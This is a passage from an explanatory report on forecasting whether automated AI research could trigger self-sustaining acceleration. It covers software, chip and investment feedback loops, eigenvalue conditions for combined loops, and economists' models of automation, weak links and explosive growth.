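Cunningham and colleagues also list figures that AI companies could measure and share. The next table matches the most useful ones to the inputs they would improve.

| Data | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Training computing of each model since 2024 | growth of algorithmic efficiency, and so r |
| Annual research spending, with an index of input prices | growth of research effort, and so r |
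| Division of spending between salaries, experiments, data and running AI | the weight of labour, and the share for the spending method |
| Staff numbers by seniority, with researchers separate from engineers | growth of human research effort |
| Efficiency gains at several model sizes | whether 6.5 applies on fixed hardware |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | AI's direct contribution to research |
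| Research productivity with more and less capable models | the rise in research effort per ECI point |

The last item would help most, because Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence on it. They propose a randomised trial of the benefit from extra capability. Existing trials compare AI with no AI, which measures the total gain so far. A laboratory could instead assign some teams an older model and others a newer one. This would also make recruitment easier, since nobody would have to work without AI.

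The trial should compare models several ECI points apart. For two models one point apart, the threshold is a 15% difference in productivity. METR's confidence interval for returning developers, from 38% less time to 9% more, was far too wide to reveal a difference that small. For models five points apart, the threshold is a 2.2-fold difference, which even a modest trial might detect. The trial would still have to measure the progress of whole projects with a fixed supply of chips, rather than the time people spend coding.

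Surveys are cheaper. METR recommends that laboratories change their current surveys to ask about value instead of speed, and to question managers or productivity specialists, who may judge the gains more objectively than the people using the tools. Repeating the survey with each new model would at least show whether the gain per ECI point is rising, provided people exaggerate by about the same factor each time.

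Some of the missing figures probably exist already. According to Anthropic's September measurements, safety work used about 6% of all its research computing in one week of July, and about 12% of the computing for AI-driven research. To calculate the second percentage, Anthropic must have measured how much computing AI-driven research used. Publishing that total, together with research spending, would provide much of the information needed to calculate the share that the spending method uses.

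## Add the loops through chips and investment

The rough calibration from late 2026, which holds the number of chips fixed, gives the software loop a strength of about 0.56. But better AI can help people design faster chips, robots may one day build the factories that make them, and a laboratory with a better model earns more money to spend on computing power. A software loop too weak to sustain an acceleration could therefore be part of a larger loop that is strong enough.

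To test for this, a forecaster lets chips and money respond to AI progress and holds fixed only what the loop does not produce, such as people and land. The forecaster must also drop any assumed growth in computing power, because the loop now generates that growth and keeping both would count the same chips twice.

### Better chips, more chips and more money

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use "chip technology" to mean the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which makes them, and ASML, which builds the machines TSMC uses. Chip production is the physical work of making more chips. AI could do the design work as software, but it would need robots to take over production. Investment requires neither kind of automation, since a laboratory can spend its extra revenue on whatever chips are for sale.

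All of these work more slowly than software. A better algorithm can run on every chip a laboratory already owns, while a better chip design helps only when the laboratory buys new chips. Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips and buys 50,000 a year, and a new design is twice as fast. After a year it has the computing power of 200,000 old chips instead of 150,000, a gain of a third.

Chip technology also improves more slowly. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate in *Measuring the AI Economy* that American spending on AI computing grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, and raw computing capacity by over 200%. Capacity roughly tripled each year while spending rose about 2.4-fold, so each dollar bought about 25% more computing every year. That is a gain of 0.22 log points, compared with 1.10 for algorithmic efficiency if it triples every year. Adding factories takes even longer, because each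 one takes several years to build and equip.

Chip research, however, has high returns. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill start from an r of about 5 for all inputs to hardware research. They reduce it to 3 because human thinking makes up perhaps 60% of those inputs, then double it to 6 because a laboratory with better chips can also train more capable models. They then lower it to perhaps 4 because easy discoveries have already been made, and physical limits to current chip designs might lower it further. For chip production, they argue that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which gives an r of 1 even before the robots improve.

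A high r does not make a loop fast, since a technology and the effort behind it can both grow slowly.

The next table gives their estimates of whether progress would accelerate once AI has taken over the work. Each entry in the last column also includes the loops from the rows above it.

| Loop | r | Chance that it is enough by itself | Chance together with the loops above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | around 1 | 50% | 50% |
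| Chip technology | comfortably above 1 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | robustly above 1 | 80% | 90% |

These percentages are judgements from a self-described rough research note. They leave out regulation and other human obstacles, but they are consistent with each other. If the software and chip-technology estimates were independent, the chance that at least one loop is enough would be 82.5%, and adding chip production would raise it to 96.5%. The note's figures are lower because the same problem could weaken several loops together. For example, if extra intelligence turned out to help little with research, every loop would be weaker.

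### Two technologies that improve each other

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition for combined loops. Its model has several research sectors. Progress or automation in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research.

The condition uses a table of elasticities, called a matrix. Each entry is the percentage rise in one sector's new technology per year when the level of technology in a given sector rises by 1%. Here is an invented example with two sectors:

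| | 1% better software | 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| New software per year | +0.7% | +0.4% |
| New chip technology per year | +0.3% | +0.8% |

Neither software nor chip technology accelerates alone. If software doubles while chips stay the same, the amount of new software per year rises by a factor of 2^0.7, or 1.62, which is less than the doubling in total software, so software's growth rate falls by 19%. If chips double while software stays the same, the growth rate of chip technology falls by 13%.

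Now suppose software and chip technology both double. New software per year rises by a factor of 2^(0.7+0.4), and new chip technology per year by 2^(0.3+0.8). Both factors equal 2^1.1, or about 2.14. Yearly additions therefore grow by more than the levels, which only doubled, so both growth rates rise by about 7%.

The exponent 1.1 is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. In general, there is some combination of improvements that raises every sector's new technology in the same proportions as the improvements themselves, and the eigenvalue is the multiple by which it does so. The combination here is simply equal improvements in both. The system accelerates if the largest eigenvalue exceeds one. For two sectors it is

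½ × [a + d + √((a − d)² + 4bc)]

where a and d are the own elasticities (0.7 and 0.8) and b and c are the cross elasticities (0.4 and 0.3). The square root is 0.7, so the result is ½ × (1.5 + 0.7) = 1.1.

If the first doubling takes a year in each case, the later ones take:

| Doubling | Software alone | Chips alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 5th | 28 months | 21 months | 9.1 months |
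| 10th | 78 months | 42 months | 6.4 months |

Chip research and software research each have to speed up the other. If better chips speed up software research but better software doesn't speed up chip research, c is zero and the largest eigenvalue is only 0.8. If c keeps its original value, halving b from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers the largest eigenvalue to exactly one.

The s in 1/(1−s) is the loop strength, the percentage by which software improves further after a 1% improvement has gone around the loop. Software that is 1% better eventually raises chip technology by 0.3/(1−0.8), or 1.5%. Those chips eventually raise software by a further 1.5 × 0.4/(1−0.7), or 2%. The loop strength is therefore 2. The eigenvalue, 1.1, is a different quantity and does not belong in the formula.

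Neither number includes delays. If chip designers took five years to use better software, the eigenvalue would still be 1.1, but the acceleration would take much longer to appear.

### A singularity within six years

In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that fully automating software research, with only 5% automation in other sectors, produces a singularity within six years.

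*Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (2025), a set of slides by the same four authors, helps explain it. The slides use an earlier calibration, so the numbers below illustrate the mechanism but do not reproduce the six-year result.

In the slides, AI labour is the product of software quality, the number of chips and the quality of each chip. Suppose AI does all the research on software and chips. If AI labour rises by 1%, software eventually improves by r_software percent and chips by r_chips percent. Because AI labour is the product of these factors, it rises by the sum of the two percentages. This is why Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill add the r values of different loops. If AI does only part of the work in a sector, that sector's r is reduced in proportion.

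Automating ordinary production also helps, since extra output pays for extra chips. So does automating research in the rest of the economy, which raises output less directly. With the estimates in the slides, growth explodes if the contributions add up to more than one:

| Sector | Share of tasks that AI does | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| Chip research | 5% | 5 | 0.25 |
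| Production | 5% | 1 | 0.05 |
| Other research | 5% | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Total | | | 1.33 |

Chip research has a weight of 5, the value of r from Moore's law, and accounts for most of what the 5% adds. It would sustain the loop by itself if AI did more than 20% of it. The loop through capital in an economy without AI is far weaker. With the slides' values for that case, a 1% improvement in technology pays for enough extra research equipment to raise technology by only another 0.05%.

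The total depends heavily on r for software. It falls to 1.15 if r is 0.83, the value estimated from the chess engine Stockfish. It falls further, to 1.05, if the weight on chip research is also 3 instead of 5, to allow for the inputs that AI labour does not replace.

Small changes like these greatly shift the date when the model reaches infinity. As a rough guide, we can treat each total as the loop strength of a single technology with β = 1 whose first doubling takes a year. The model then reaches infinity after about 5 years with a total of 1.33, 10 years with 1.15 and 29 years with 1.05.

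#### Bottlenecks

The slides combine human and AI labour with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of one, so more AI labour can raise a sector's research effort without limit even if AI does only 5% of the tasks. At that share, a millionfold increase in AI labour doubles research effort. If σ is 0.5, unlimited AI labour can raise research effort by at most 11%, because 0.95^(−2) is 1.11. Automating a fixed 5% of tasks would then give a small one-off gain.

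According to the 2026 paper, its result holds despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough. This resembles Tadepalli's condition that the human-only share must keep shrinking, and it means the 5% has to grow if tasks are complements. Accepting the six-year figure therefore means accepting a forecast about automation in chip companies and elsewhere, where there is much less evidence than for software.

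Computing power for experiments is another possible bottleneck. If it limits the software contribution to the 0.53 calculated earlier for fixed hardware, the total is only 0.86. However, the chips that this larger loop produces could also run experiments, which would reduce the shortfall.

### Three terms for one laboratory

Cunningham and colleagues apply the eigenvalue condition to a laboratory that spends part of its income on chips and data. They show that it amounts to adding three terms:

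core loop + training loop + research-computing loop > 1

Besides the core software loop, two other loops run through investment. In the training loop, more capable AI raises output, and the extra output pays for training computing power and data, which make AI more capable without new algorithms. In the research-computing loop, the extra output pays for experiments and for running AI researchers, which lead to better algorithms.

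With illustrative values of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3, the total is 1.1. None of the loops would be enough alone. If customers paid nothing extra for better AI, the training and research-computing loops would both be zero, and the total would fall to 0.6.

A forecaster cannot choose the last two values freely, because both depend on how much output rises with capability. If better algorithms and more training computing power raise capability equally, and data is left out, then

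research-computing loop = training loop × r × computing's share of research spending

With a training loop of 0.2, a research-computing loop of 0.3 requires an r of at least 1.5. If r is 1 and computing is two thirds of research spending, the research-computing loop is only 0.13, and the total falls to 0.93.

Cunningham and colleagues did not calibrate this version of the condition. It needs five further elasticities, and they expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the core loop. Their other figures do allow a rough calculation, however. The core loop supplies 0.56, so the economic loops have to supply 0.44. With the same elasticity of capability as before (6.5), r at 1 and computing at two thirds of spending, the economic loops add up to

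(rise in output per ECI point) × 6.5 × (1 + 2/3)

For this to reach 0.44, each ECI point has to raise output by about 4%. Whether it does depends on what "output" means.

### A firm's revenue and an economy's output

Cunningham and colleagues let output mean either a single company's revenue or GDP. They consider it obvious that the company version of the loop already operates, and they note that it could speed up AI progress without affecting the wider economy much.

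Revenue at leading laboratories has roughly tripled each year, with Anthropic among the exceptions. If AI gains about 17 ECI points a year, revenue rises by ln 3 / 17, or 6.5%, per point. The economic loops then contribute 0.70, bringing the total to 1.26. That would put a laboratory above the threshold, but only if better models caused all of its revenue growth. If they caused half, and the rest came from customers catching up with what AI could already do, the total would be 0.91.

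The same calculation gives a very different answer for the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 5,000 executives expected AI to raise their firms' output by an average of 0.8% over three years. Spread over 51 ECI points, this is less than 0.02% per point, and the economic loops add about 0.002 to the core loop's 0.56.

Both results can be true because a company can grow in ways that an industry cannot. A laboratory gets some of its new revenue from its competitors' customers, and it can outbid those competitors for chips. Suppose ten equal laboratories share a fixed supply of chips, and one of them doubles its budget. Total spending and the price of a chip both rise by 10%. The laboratory that doubled its budget gets 1.82 times as many chips as before, while each of the others gets 9% fewer. If all ten double their budgets, the price doubles and nobody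 gets any more chips.

Estimating the field's investment loop from one successful company is therefore a mistake, because that company's figures hold only if suppliers can deliver more at roughly the old price. When electricity connections or memory chips are scarce, extra money buys less extra computing, and the loop weakens for every company.

### Earlier simulations

Tom Davidson built an influential earlier model of these loops in 2023, which he described in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. In the model, AI capabilities increase continuously with the computing power used for training, so AI takes over work gradually. As Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports, he predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100%. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another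 year. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers change the inputs and rerun the model.

Epoch AI's own model, *GATE* (2025), covers investment in more detail. Investment buys chips and funds hardware and software research. The resulting computing power automates tasks, and the extra output funds more investment. Expanding too quickly adds costs, and users can set limits on energy and hardware efficiency. An imaginary planner who knows the future chooses investment to maximise the value of consumption over time.

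The planner invests far more than anyone does in practice. In Potlogea and Ho (2025), *AI and explosive growth redux*, the best level of AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. They compare this with the $500 billion commitment to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. They reason that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so automating their work sooner would justify an enormous investment.

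The world economy also grows by 23% in 2027 in the default simulation, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They tried to slow the simulated growth by adding investor uncertainty, benefits of research that investors cannot capture, and displaced workers who never find other tasks. With all three, the economy still grows by 12% a year once AI has automated 40% of tasks. Uncertainty and the uncaptured benefits together lower initial investment only to about 15% of world output.

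Potlogea and Ho take the results as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they admit that they cannot identify the main reason for the gap and that investors may see flaws in the model. Because the model misses actual investment by such a wide margin, it is a weak guide to how quickly the investment loop would run. GATE is also not useful for studying the software loop, because it allows a software intelligence explosion only if the whole economy grows at absurd rates, such as 1,000% a year.

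### Who pays for the chips

In Korinek and McKelvey's figures, higher spending has contributed about four times as much to the growth of AI computing as cheaper computing has. A tripling of capacity is 1.10 log points, of which 0.88 come from higher spending and 0.22 from cheaper computing.

Cunningham and colleagues note that laboratories fund those budgets mainly from outside investment rather than revenue. Suppose a laboratory earns $10 billion, raises $20 billion from investors and spends all $30 billion on research. The next year its revenue triples to $30 billion. If investors contribute nothing that year, the laboratory can spend only what it spent before. If they contribute another $20 billion, it can spend $50 billion, about 1.7 times as much. To triple its spending, it needs investors to triple their contribution too.

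Investors' money can still be part of the loop. Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring how much a better model adds to a laboratory's whole budget, through fundraising as well as sales. But investors' funding depends on their expectations, and they may invest heavily after one impressive model and refuse after the next. Nobody has a credible estimate of how financing costs change as models improve.

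Investors may also want to see results before each expansion. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met with disbelief when he tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024. It predicts that investors will prefer tenfold steps to a single thousandfold expansion, deciding after each step whether to continue. Computing grows tenfold a year if each step takes a year, but only 3.2-fold a year if longer construction times stretch each step to two years, even if investors approve every request.

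In Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*, a speaker expects the roughly fivefold annual growth in computing to slow within two years, and thinks it has probably already fallen below that rate. Local opposition is another obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over three years totalled $85 billion.

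Even with willing investors and suppliers, spending on AI computing could not keep growing at its recent pace for long. Suppose it starts at 1% of an economy's output and grows by 140% a year, while output grows by 5%. It would reach 10% of output in less than three years and exceed total output in less than six. Cunningham and colleagues describe this limit as running out of GDP.

Once spending can grow only as fast as output, computing grows by about 31% a year if each dollar continues to buy 25% more each year. This is about a quarter of the recent rate in log points. A loop below the threshold amplifies the growth that computing supplies, so computing's contribution to AI progress would also fall by about three quarters in the long run. Spending could sustain faster growth only if AI made the whole economy grow faster.

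## Check whether faster AI progress reaches economic output

AI research can accelerate without the whole economy growing faster. A laboratory's algorithmic efficiency might double every few months while output in most industries still grows by 2% a year. A forecaster who finds a self-sustaining acceleration therefore has to check whether it is in AI research alone or also in economic output.

### Narrow and broad capability

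Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow AI capability, which helps AI systems improve algorithms, from broad capability, which raises economic output. The software loop needs only narrow capability. It can sustain itself if better algorithms make AI better at finding algorithms, even if the same AI gets no better at running a warehouse or treating patients.

They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, and expect it in tasks whose results are easy to check, such as software, games and mathematics. For example, an AI system can try hundreds of changes to a piece of training code overnight and keep the ones that make it run faster. Anthropic uses a task like this to test how much its models can speed up training code. But a single trial of a plan to reorganise a hospital might take a year, and the outcome would depend on many things besides the plan.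 AI could therefore solve old problems in mathematics and rapidly improve its own algorithms while hospitals run much as they did before.

The condition for broad capability to accelerate has an extra term:

(% rise in new algorithmic improvements per year from 1% more efficiency) + superelasticity > 1

The first term includes both the direct effect of efficiency and its effect through AI researchers. If it exceeds one, efficiency itself accelerates. The superelasticity measures how the benefit to broad capability changes as efficiency rises. It is zero if each doubling of efficiency raises broad capability by the same percentage, and negative if each doubling raises it by a smaller percentage than the last.

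Suppose the first term is 1.2 and the superelasticity is −0.3. Their sum is 0.9, so efficiency accelerates but broad capability slows. Growth rates in the table are relative to the start.

| Algorithmic efficiency, relative to the start | Growth rate of efficiency | Rise in broad capability from 1% more efficiency | Growth rate of broad capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 32 | 2 | 0.35% | 0.7 |
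| about 1,000 | 4 | 0.13% | 0.5 |
| about 1 million | 16 | 0.016% | 0.25 |

If this pattern continued, broad capability would never exceed 28 times its starting level. The economy would get a one-off gain, even though the loop is self-sustaining inside the laboratory.

For AI capability as a whole, Cunningham and colleagues guess that the superelasticity is close to zero. Over many orders of magnitude, multiplying training compute by a given factor has added about the same number of ECI points each time. However, the ECI is based on benchmarks with answers that someone can mark, so its steady rise is weak evidence about work whose results are hard to check.

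A narrow acceleration could also broaden. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI system built to optimise benchmarks might discover algorithms that learn from very few examples and keep learning while people use them. Such algorithms would also help with messy jobs.

### If software became free

Even perfect AI in one sector may add little to total output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate the gain from doing some of the economy's tasks infinitely well:

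output after / output before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the share of spending that goes on those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks across the economy. Software is about 2% of American output. With σ at 0.3, the value they prefer, unlimited free software raises output by a factor of (1/0.98)^0.43, or 1.009, which is a gain of 0.9%. The gain is small because free software does not build houses or look after children.

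The calculation holds the output of all other tasks fixed. If the people and equipment that used to produce software moved to the rest of the economy, the total gain would be about 2.9%. Either way, the gain is a one-time rise in the level of output and doesn't change its long-run growth rate.

The 2% covers only what software does today, though. If an AI system takes over an accountant's work, s must also include accounting's share of spending. Jones and Tonetti also consider automating all cognitive work that someone could do remotely on a computer, which they put at half of labour income, or a third of output.

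| σ | Gain from free software | Gain from free cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 238% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

### Weak links in past automation

These calculations assume that a fixed set of tasks is automated, but in practice automation keeps spreading to new ones. Jones and Tonetti use American history to estimate how much this spread contributes to growth. In their model, firms do each task with machines or people, whichever is cheaper. Because σ is well below one, the tasks that improve slowest, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links, hold back total output.

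Computers provide some evidence for a low σ. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share of income should have grown. Instead, that share fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, because the price of computing fell faster than its use grew.

Firms switch a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch doesn't immediately raise productivity. Productivity rises later, as the machines improve faster than people do. To measure automation, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how automated each one was in different decades. They call this measurement "heroic". By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

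They then split productivity growth (growth in output beyond what extra machines and workers explain) into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + machines' share of income × machines' lead over people

For private business since 1950, the baseline is about −0.1% a year, machines receive 35% of income, and their productivity at a given task grows 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. Total growth is therefore −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2% a year. Without further automation after 1950, at least 87% of this growth would not have happened, because machines would have kept improving at the same third of the tasks while the other two thirds limited output.

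This result depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. Halving the estimated speed of automation cuts the machines' estimated lead from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti plan to refine its instructions and repeat the exercise many times.

### Two simulated futures

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines far more than they improve people, so firms automate more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. They set λ to 1 and β to 3, following Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole economy. In one simulation, machines improve at their past rate across private business, and in the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry. The figures come from the March 2026 version, which they label preliminary.

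| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Economic growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | above 6% by 2030, near 10% by 2040 |
| Loop strength | 0.95 | 2.06 |

In the first simulation, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than with constant growth. In the second, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

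Jones and Tonetti write the strength of the loop as Φ, and their loop runs through the whole economy, including investment in machines. With population growing by 1% a year, growth in the first simulation eventually reaches 0.95 × 1% / (1 − 0.95), or 19% a year, but it rises so slowly that it is still below 3% in 2075. For about 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether people always keep 3% of the tasks or machines eventually take over all of them.

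An approximate formula shows how close the first simulation is to the threshold:

loop strength ≈ (people's yearly improvement + automation rate / (1−σ)) / output growth

The automation rate is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With the values for private business, the loop strength is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or about 1. If σ is 0.5 instead of 0.3, with the other inputs unchanged, the loop strength is 1.3 and growth eventually explodes. If the automation rate is half as high, the loop strength is below 0.6. The evidence on past automation therefore doesn't establish which side of the threshold the economy is on. The simulations are more informative about speed, since growth takes decades to explode even with a loop strength of 2.

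They are less informative about an acceleration that starts inside AI laboratories. The model has a single stock of ideas for the whole economy, with λ/β at one third. It has no separate AI research sector with an r near one, where progress could speed up long before the rest of the economy did. The computer-industry simulation is a rough substitute, because it assumes faster automation instead of deriving it from AI research.

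In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor, who had heard Jones present the work, objects mainly to its pace of automation. He quotes a figure of 13% growth by 2040 for the fastest scenario, apparently from a revised version of the paper, but expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will happen earlier.

Charles Jones makes the wider argument in his essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will accelerate growth, even though American growth has long been steady. But he argues that large gains have to wait until machines take over the vast majority of weak links. In his example, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) bases its title's conclusion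 partly on this essay, and notes that Jones accepts that AI capabilities will keep growing very rapidly.

Jones adds that weak links may bring the risks of AI forward even as they delay its benefits. Raising output requires improving nearly every link, but breaking just one can cause great damage. For example, someone could hack the financial system using an AI system that surpasses people only at software engineering. Faster AI progress in a narrow area could therefore do serious harm before it visibly affects output.

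### When machines can replace people everywhere

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that standard growth models predict explosive growth, which they define as more than 30% a year, once AI can flexibly replace human labour. Their first argument relies on inputs that an economy can accumulate by investing part of its output. An economy can accumulate machines this way, but not human workers. If AI systems and robots can do people's jobs, it can accumulate labour too.

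Suppose an economy doubles its factories, robots and AI workers. With the same technology, it can run two copies of everything and double its output. It also doubles its research input. If λ/β is 0.32, Bloom and colleagues' figure, this eventually raises technology by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 1.25. Output is then 2.5 times as high, although inputs only doubled. The economy can now invest 2.5 times as much, so its inputs grow at a faster rate than before, and growth accelerates.

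In general, this requires

λ/β + k > 1

where k is the percentage rise in output from 1% more of all accumulable inputs, with technology held constant. In the example k is 1, but anything above 0.68 is enough. Trammell and Korinek also find that growth can explode when machines replace labour. In their example where only land stays fixed, k is 0.95 and the sum is 1.27, so a fixed supply of land would not prevent the acceleration. By contrast, if human labour stays essential and earns two thirds of income, k is about a third and the sum is only 0.65.

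Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument doesn't depend on technological progress. If a company can buy the equivalent of a worker cheaply enough, the AI workforce can grow quickly through investment alone. They estimate the cost at about $15,000 per AI worker, based on the price of computing hardware and a rough figure for how much computing the human brain does. At that price, the economy could grow 30% a year by saving 20% of its output, but at $50,000 per worker it would have to save 46%. The growth rate would stay constant, as in the AK model.

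Their third argument is that automating many tasks within a short time could cause a large surge in output. The surge might be temporary, so this alone could be only a one-off gain.

Jones and Tonetti agree with Erdil and Besiroglu that growth explodes if machines take over every task, and some of their simulations show this. The two papers start from different premises about the last tasks that people do. Erdil and Besiroglu's first two arguments begin with AI that can already replace workers, while Jones and Tonetti ask how long it takes to get there and whether some tasks will always need people. They say people will probably keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as calming an elderly patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom.

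Even a few such tasks make a large difference when σ is low. If machines did 95% of tasks infinitely well and people did the other 5%, Jones and Tonetti's formula with σ at 0.3 gives a 3.6-fold rise in output. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at their remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. If machines took over the last 5% too, growth would explode.

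In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) likewise traces most of the disagreement to weak links. AI researchers and chief executives expect large effects on growth within decades or even years, while many economists expect bottlenecks to delay them. The forecasts are closer than they look because they often cover different periods. For example, Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of this century at about one half, which is compatible with modest growth for the next decade or two.

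Historical data also can't show how soon the last tasks will be automated. Jones and Tonetti's automation rates come from machines that people designed. Those rates could be far too low if AI research accelerated and produced broadly capable systems, though they might remain a reasonable guide if the acceleration stayed narrow.

### What surveys and output data can show

Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives for *Firm Data on AI* (2026), the source of the 0.8% output forecast that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Nine in ten executives reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. That is nearly half a percentage point a year, which would be noticeable in an economy growing by 2% a year but far from explosive.

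The survey cannot show why the effect has been so small. AI may lack the broad capability that most firms need, firms may be slow to adopt it, or weak links may limit the gains. These explanations lead to different forecasts. If slow adoption is the cause, existing models would still produce a large gain as more firms use them, whereas if AI lacks broad capability, the gain would depend on better models.

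Output figures also leave out some of the benefits. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026, cited by Cunningham and colleagues) used online experiments to measure how much people would want to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The value to users was substantially higher than the providers' revenue. GDP mainly counts what people pay, so it can stay almost flat while a cheap or free service makes many people better off.

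Counts of activity, such as the eightfold rise in lines of code at Anthropic, have the opposite problem. They can overstate the gain in output, because someone has to review, test and adopt new software before it adds to output. If a firm's programmers write eight times as much code but its reviewers can check only 30% more, the firm can release at most 30% more software of the same kind.

None of these measurements can show whether a loop inside AI laboratories is above the threshold. If AI made 20,000 researchers at the leading laboratories four times as productive, a survey of the whole economy would not detect the change, because those researchers would be only about one in 8,000 of America's roughly 165 million workers. The finding that nine in ten firms see no effect is therefore compatible with both a very weak software loop and a self-sustaining one.

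Strong output growth would not prove that a loop exists either, because firms' output could rise for years as they learn to use existing AI, even if AI itself stopped improving. The survey is more relevant to the loop that runs through economy-wide investment.

Cunningham and colleagues ask for data that link AI use on particular tasks to firm or sector output and track how the effects change as capabilities improve. A forecaster could use such data to compare successive models at firms that had fully adopted each one. If the output gain from each doubling of algorithmic efficiency kept shrinking while efficiency accelerated, that would be evidence of a narrow acceleration.

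## Work out how fast and how long an acceleration would run

If the loop strength is above one, AI progress accelerates as AI improves, but a forecaster cannot tell from that alone how fast progress will get or when the acceleration will end. Progress can become faster without continuing to accelerate, as when a laboratory adopts one good tool. It can also accelerate for years without heading for a finite-time singularity.

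In the running example, the first doubling of A takes a year, the loop strength is 1.2 and β is 1, so the growth rate takes almost seven years to rise tenfold. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the growth rate could rise tenfold in about 17 months after full automation. Their first doubling takes 4.5 months instead of a year. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

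A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means that doubling research effort multiplies yearly progress by 2.6. One would expect a lower λ because two copies of a research team may make the same discovery twice, as *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains. If λ/β stays the same, the tenfold rise takes about 23 months with a λ of 1 and 32 months with a λ of 0.7.

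The calculation also leaves out the time needed to train models. After 17 months A would be doubling roughly every 12 days, but Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more. If every improvement had to wait for such a run, each new model would have to be more than 200 times as efficient as the last to keep up that pace.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

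The models so far use differential equations, in which the rate of progress at any moment depends on the level of technology at that moment. An improvement therefore speeds up research as soon as a laboratory finds it. The philosopher Toby Ord examines this assumption in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), but he first shows that even with instant feedback, growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity.

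To find out whether a path reaches infinity, he adds up the time that each small rise in A takes:

time to infinity = ∫ dA / f(A)

where f(A) is the new technology per year at level A. If the total is finite, the path has a singularity. The table gives an example of each kind of growth. In every row, A starts at 2 and reaches 4 after one year.

| New technology per year | A after 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years | Kind of growth |
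|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 6 | 8 | 12 | linear |
| proportional to √A | 6.7 | 10 | 19 | quadratic |
| proportional to A | 8 | 16 | 64 | exponential |
| proportional to A × log A | 16 | 256 | 4.3 billion | doubly exponential |
| proportional to A² | infinite | | | singular |

In the fourth row, the first four doublings take 12, 7, 5 and 3.9 months. These times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a series with no finite sum, so A never becomes infinite. In the last row, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into two years and A becomes infinite by the end of them.

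The standard research equation cannot produce the fourth row. Under full automation, new technology per year is proportional to A^(1+λ−β) in that equation, which gives a singularity if the exponent is even slightly above one. Ord calls this exponent r, which differs from the returns to research, λ/β. Ord suggests that A × log A could arise if the number of AI researchers is proportional to A and each one becomes a little more productive as their numbers grow, because they learn from each other. But he acknowledges that duplicated work or harder problems could easily change the result.

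Rising growth rates are therefore weak evidence of a coming singularity. Suppose a laboratory's technology grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. This is faster than exponential growth, but if the rate keeps rising by ten points a month, the level of technology, A, is still finite at every date.

### How long each generation takes

A laboratory has to design, train and test a model before that model can help with the next one. The generation time is the time between one improvement and the next one it helps to make.

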